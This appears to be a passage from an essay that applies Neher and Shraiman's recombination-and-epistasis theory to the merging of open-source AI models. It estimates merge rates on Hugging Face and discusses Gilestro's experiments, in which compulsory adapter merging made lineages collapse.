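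To find where one outcome gives way to the other, Neher and Shraiman looked for a steady state in which no clone takes over. Outcrossing creates genotypes with epistatic fitness E at a rate rρ(E), where ρ is the distribution from which new combinations get their E. It also breaks up existing genotypes at rate r, while selection multiplies them at a rate E − Ē, their advantage over the mean. The two processes balance when the share of the population at each value of E is

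ω(E) = rρ(E) / (r + Ē − E)

This makes sense only if E stays below r + Ē for every genotype. If some genotype exceeds that value, the denominator becomes negative and no balance exists, because the genotype multiplies faster than outcrossing destroys it. The critical rate is therefore

r_c ≈ E_max − Ē

where E_max is the largest epistatic fitness that the population comes across before it runs out of variation.

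Above the critical rate, no combination lasts. At r = 0.4, an allele spends an average of 2.5 generations in one combination before outcrossing gives it new partners. Over many such moves, good and bad values of E largely cancel, leaving the allele's average effect. Below the critical rate, whole clones compete. Neher and Shraiman point out in their 2011 review that the alleles in the winning clone then take over even if their average effects are poor.

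They illustrated both cases with simulated populations of 500 individuals, in which all variation in fitness was epistatic, with a variance of 0.005. At r = 0.1, a few clones soon made up most of the population. At r = 0.4, outcrossing kept producing new genotypes, and no genotype persisted for many generations.

The critical rate is proportional to the standard deviation of E, so stronger epistasis requires more frequent outcrossing. It depends only weakly on the size of the population. The 2011 review supplies a rough estimate, which for a population of N individuals is

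r_c ≈ σ_E √(2 ln N)

For the simulated populations this gives about 0.25, between the two rates tested. With a million individuals it would be 0.37. Without epistasis, clones take over only when r is as low as about 1/N, so even rare outcrossing is enough for selection to act on single alleles.

### The best final result comes just below the threshold

Selection on single alleles is slow because fitness differences between individuals are spread over many loci. With 100 loci, the effect of a typical allele is only about a tenth of the fitness difference between two typical individuals, so allele frequencies change about ten times more slowly above the threshold than below it.

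Selection on average effects also doesn't produce the fittest population. Neher and Shraiman recorded the fitness of the genotype that finally took over at different outcrossing rates. With no outcrossing, it couldn't be fitter than the best genotype present at the start. Some outcrossing improved the result, because it created more combinations and selection could still multiply the best of them. Final fitness peaked just below the critical rate and then dropped sharply, because selection on average effects doesn't favor the extra fitness that comes from a good combination.

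A developer's two possible aims in merging therefore conflict. If the only aim is the best final model, the developer should merge often, but not so often that merging breaks up good combinations before anyone can copy them. Letting components spread on their own contribution requires merging more often than that and accepting a somewhat worse result. However, the simulation starts with all its variation and adds none, so the trade-off could differ in a population that keeps acquiring new components.

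### Groups that move as blocks

A third regime can exist between these two. In their second version of the model, Neher and Shraiman placed 100 loci along a chromosome and gave three clusters of neighbouring loci especially strong interactions. As they raised the crossover rate, distant parts of the chromosome became independent first, while each cluster still spread or disappeared as a block. The clusters broke up only at higher rates. Crossovers were equally likely everywhere, but the survivors' ancestors had mostly recombined outside the clusters, because crossovers inside a cluster produced unfit offspring.

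A block, like a whole genotype, holds together if its epistatic advantage exceeds the rate at which recombination cuts through it. Only about 3% of random cuts fall within any given layer of a 32-layer model, so a group of interacting components in one layer could spread as a block with an advantage of little more than 3%, even if every new model came from a merge cut at a random point.

Small groups can hold together even when a merge picks every component separately. The components *a* and *b*, each harmful alone, together raised a model from 50 to 58. If a carrier of both merges with a model that has neither, a quarter of the children get both. Each child has two parents, so merging multiplies the frequency of a rare pair by 2 × ¼, or ½, where copying would leave it unchanged. With an advantage of s per point, the pair's frequency changes each generation by a factor of

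(1 − r/2) e^(8s)

If s is 0.01, the pair spreads only while merges produce less than about 15% of new models. If s is 0.1, it spreads at any r. Strong selection can therefore establish a pair that would die out under weak selection with the same amount of merging.

### How often developers merge

In a population of AI models, r corresponds to the share of new models that developers make by merging several parents instead of fine-tuning one. Public records on Hugging Face allow a rough estimate. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, reconstructed family links from the records of about 2.6 million models, as they stood on 3 February 2026. They counted:

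| How developers derived the model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Training an adapter | 270,177 |
| Fine-tuning | 243,502 |
| Quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) | 124,908 |
| Merging | 14,455 |

Merges make up 2.2% of this total. But most adapters and quantised copies have no offspring. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found in an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models that both were far less likely than fine-tunes to have any. If we count only merges and fine-tunes, merges make up 5.6%, which is probably the better estimate of r for models that could become parents.

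At that rate, a lineage would average about 18 generations between merges. Some families on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations deep, but long lines of descent are rare. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child pairs among fine-tunes, 40,922 grandparent-grandchild pairs, and only 10,965 great-grandparent-great-grandchild pairs. Most fine-tuning lineages therefore end long before they reach 18 generations.

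The estimate of r could be wrong in either direction. Only about 29% of the models that Wei and colleagues examined had a usable record of their parents, and developers may document merges more or less carefully than fine-tunes. The label "merge" also covers some models that don't recombine anything. Eagle2.5-8B, one of Wei and colleagues' examples, joins an image encoder to a language model, and the two have no matching positions where a component of one could replace a component of the other.

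The share also varies by field. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, so r should be higher for language models alone than overall.

### Whether the offspring become parents

The second condition, that better offspring become the next parents, looks weak in the public population too. Only 29,286 of the models studied by Wei and colleagues had both a recorded parent and recorded descendants, which is fewer than one in twenty of the derived models. For each of these, they asked whether developers in the following 90 days built on the model or on its parent. Their index is

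(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X counts new models derived only from the model in question, Z those derived only from its parent, and Y those derived from both. It runs from −1, when everybody stays with the parent, to 1, when everybody moves to the child. The mean was −0.53, with the largest group near −1.

A child can have a low value and still be successful. If 20 developers build on a fine-tune, it has far more descendants than most models, but its index is −0.96 if 1,000 build on the famous base it came from. The finding does show that developers keep returning to a small number of old bases. This keeps the positions of components matched across models, which helps merging, but it also means that improvements in one generation often don't reach the next.

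Horwitz and colleagues measured a model's influence by how often people downloaded its descendants, and found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings. They note that merging may not be the cause. Developers probably choose to merge models that are already good and popular.

We can't compare r directly with the critical rate, because nobody has measured how strongly selection among public models depends on epistasis. But the rough formula suggests that, with 29,286 parents and r at 5.6%, selection would act on whole models if the standard deviation of E were above about 0.012, so that good and bad combinations differed in their expected number of descendants by little more than 1%. Actual differences in the number of descendants are far larger. Most of them probably come from a model's publisher, timing or licence, but epistasis would need to explain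 only a tiny part of them for selection to act on whole models.

Selection in the public population therefore probably acts mainly on whole models. This is uncertain, though, because fine-tuning isn't exact copying and may break up good combinations even without merging. Some updates may also interact very little, like the most robust of the single-fact adapters that Rahamim and colleagues tested.

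By contrast, a developer running a private evolutionary search over merge recipes can produce nearly every new model by merging, so r can be close to 1.

### Six generations of merging

In most experiments with repeated merging, the models learn nothing new between merges. Gilestro ran one in which they did. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model. In each of six generations, Gilestro trained every lineage's inherited adapter on one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. The training data were 300 examples of the new skill, plus 150 of older skills to prevent forgetting.

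The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. A partner from another lineage therefore knew useful things at first, and nothing new by the end. To merge, Gilestro averaged two adapters in the proportions 50:50, 30:70 or 70:30, whichever scored best on a validation set. The populations differed in their rule for merging, and Gilestro ran each rule three times:

| Rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
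|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if it beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Always merge through generation 2, then never | 0.793 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge did about as well as those that never merged, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They lost old skills as well as new ones, ending at 0.24 on the old skills, while lineages that never merged or merged optionally stayed near 0.78. When lineages practised old skills on examples they had generated themselves, those that had to merge ended at 0.31, so the source of the examples made little difference.

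Optional merging gave an early lead, with 0.68 against 0.60 in the first generation, but no lasting advantage. A single model that learned all six skills without a population also reached 0.80.

Merging with an ancestor scores 0.66, still well below never merging, so Gilestro is generous in describing it as a way to avoid the collapse entirely. The ancestor uses the same answer conventions as its descendant but lacks the three most recent skills, so averaging the two dilutes those skills. Merging with an ancestor is also hardly recombination, because the ancestor adds nothing from another lineage.

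### What caused the collapse

Gilestro expected lineages to refuse merges once their partners had nothing new to contribute. The share of merges refused under the optional rule rose from 44% to 100%, which fits that expectation. But the partners' usefulness fell steadily over the generations, so anything else that changed with time could also explain the rise.

In a second curriculum, partners could add nothing at the start, the most in the third generation, and nothing again at the end. Refusals still rose from 44% to 89%. Across both curricula, with generation held constant, refusals barely correlated with what the partner could add (−0.07, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.09). The population that stopped merging on a fixed schedule also did as well as the one with the optional rule. The optional rule seems to have worked because it stopped the merging in time, not because it selected good merges.

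Conflicting answer conventions can ruin a single merge, so they were another possible cause of the collapse. Two of the six skills required different answers to the same kind of question, "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other. Gilestro moved this pair to the first two generations in one curriculum and to the last two in another. Compulsory merging collapsed in both, to 0.28 and 0.39, while never merging gave 0.80 and 0.78. When the pair came last, the collapse began in generation 4, before the conflicting skills were introduced, so conflict can't explain when it started, though it may make each merge more harmful.

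Two explanations remain, the age of the adapters and the number of skills they hold, and these rise together in every curriculum. The adapter format may also contribute to the collapse. Gilestro used adapters of rank 16, meaning that the two thin matrices in each update share a dimension of 16. The exact average of two such updates can need a rank of 32. A child kept at rank 16 must therefore either lose part of that average or mix the thin matrices separately, which doesn't give a true average. Either error could grow as the lineages' adapters move further apart. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning would show whether the collapse depends on adapters.

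### Adding selection between lineages

In the main experiment every lineage survived whatever its score, so better offspring had no more descendants than worse ones. Gilestro therefore ran a variant with selection, in which a copy of the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one after each generation. Selection raised the average score early on, but optional merging ended slightly lower than never merging in every run, at 0.793 compared with 0.804 overall.

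Gilestro's explanation is that the curriculum eventually taught every skill to every lineage, and that the capacity of a single adapter limited performance to about 0.80. Recombination could then make lineages learn faster but not reach a higher level. This is plausible, and it means that the experiment left out the case where recombination should help most. A better test would include skills that are each taught to only one lineage, so that merging is the only way to combine them.

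Gilestro tracked the scores of whole lineages, not the spread of single components. Each merge used one ratio for the entire adapter, so everything a lineage had learned stayed linked. The collapse is good evidence against averaging adapters every generation, but it doesn't show whether a useful component can outlive a poor host.

To test whether network components can spread on their own contribution, researchers would need many more than three lineages and merges that treat parts of the network separately. They would also have to record which version of each part each child model received, then check whether the versions with the highest measured average effects became more common.

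### Blind merging and selection among offspring

Unlike most organisms, a developer can make many children from the same parents, test them all and keep the best. In simulations on rugged fitness landscapes, Gilestro compared this with blind merging, which keeps whatever child results. Epistasis is strong on such landscapes, so two good parents can easily have a child worse than either. Blind recombination worked best at lower rates when epistasis was stronger, a pattern biologists have long known. Selecting among the offspring restored the benefit of recombination on every landscape where blind recombination had lost it.

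Suppose only 2% of the possible children of two parents are better than both. A single blind merge has a 2% chance of producing one, but 50 random merges have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The developer must then run 50 tests instead of none, using a score accurate enough to recognise the better child.

In Gilestro's language-model experiments on hard tasks, the best of several sampled blends beat a blend with preset proportions in every run. In one run the preset blend failed badly, and selecting the best sampled blend avoided the failure.

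In another simulation by Gilestro, 60 agents with 12 loci each adapted to a rugged landscape over 80 generations. With recombination, selection among offspring and a rule that preserved diversity, the population came close to the best possible genotype. Without recombination, it got stuck on combinations that no small change could improve. Removing the diversity rule made it settle too early on a worse genotype, much like the ordinary genetic algorithm in the M2N2 experiments, whose models became too similar. Recombination has no effect once a population has lost its variety, because recombining identical parents only produces copies of them. The size of these effects may depend on the mutation and selection schemes, which Gilestro did not vary.

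Selection among offspring makes merging safer but may also make it harder for components to spread on their average effects. Keeping only the best of 50 children greatly strengthens selection on whole combinations, which raises the critical rate in Neher and Shraiman's model. The risk is greatest if the winners can stay in the population unchanged, as under Gilestro's optional rule, where by the last generation no lineage was still merging and r had fallen to zero. A developer who wants to select components as well as models would have to keep merging the winners with new partners, even when the first few children score lower than their parents.
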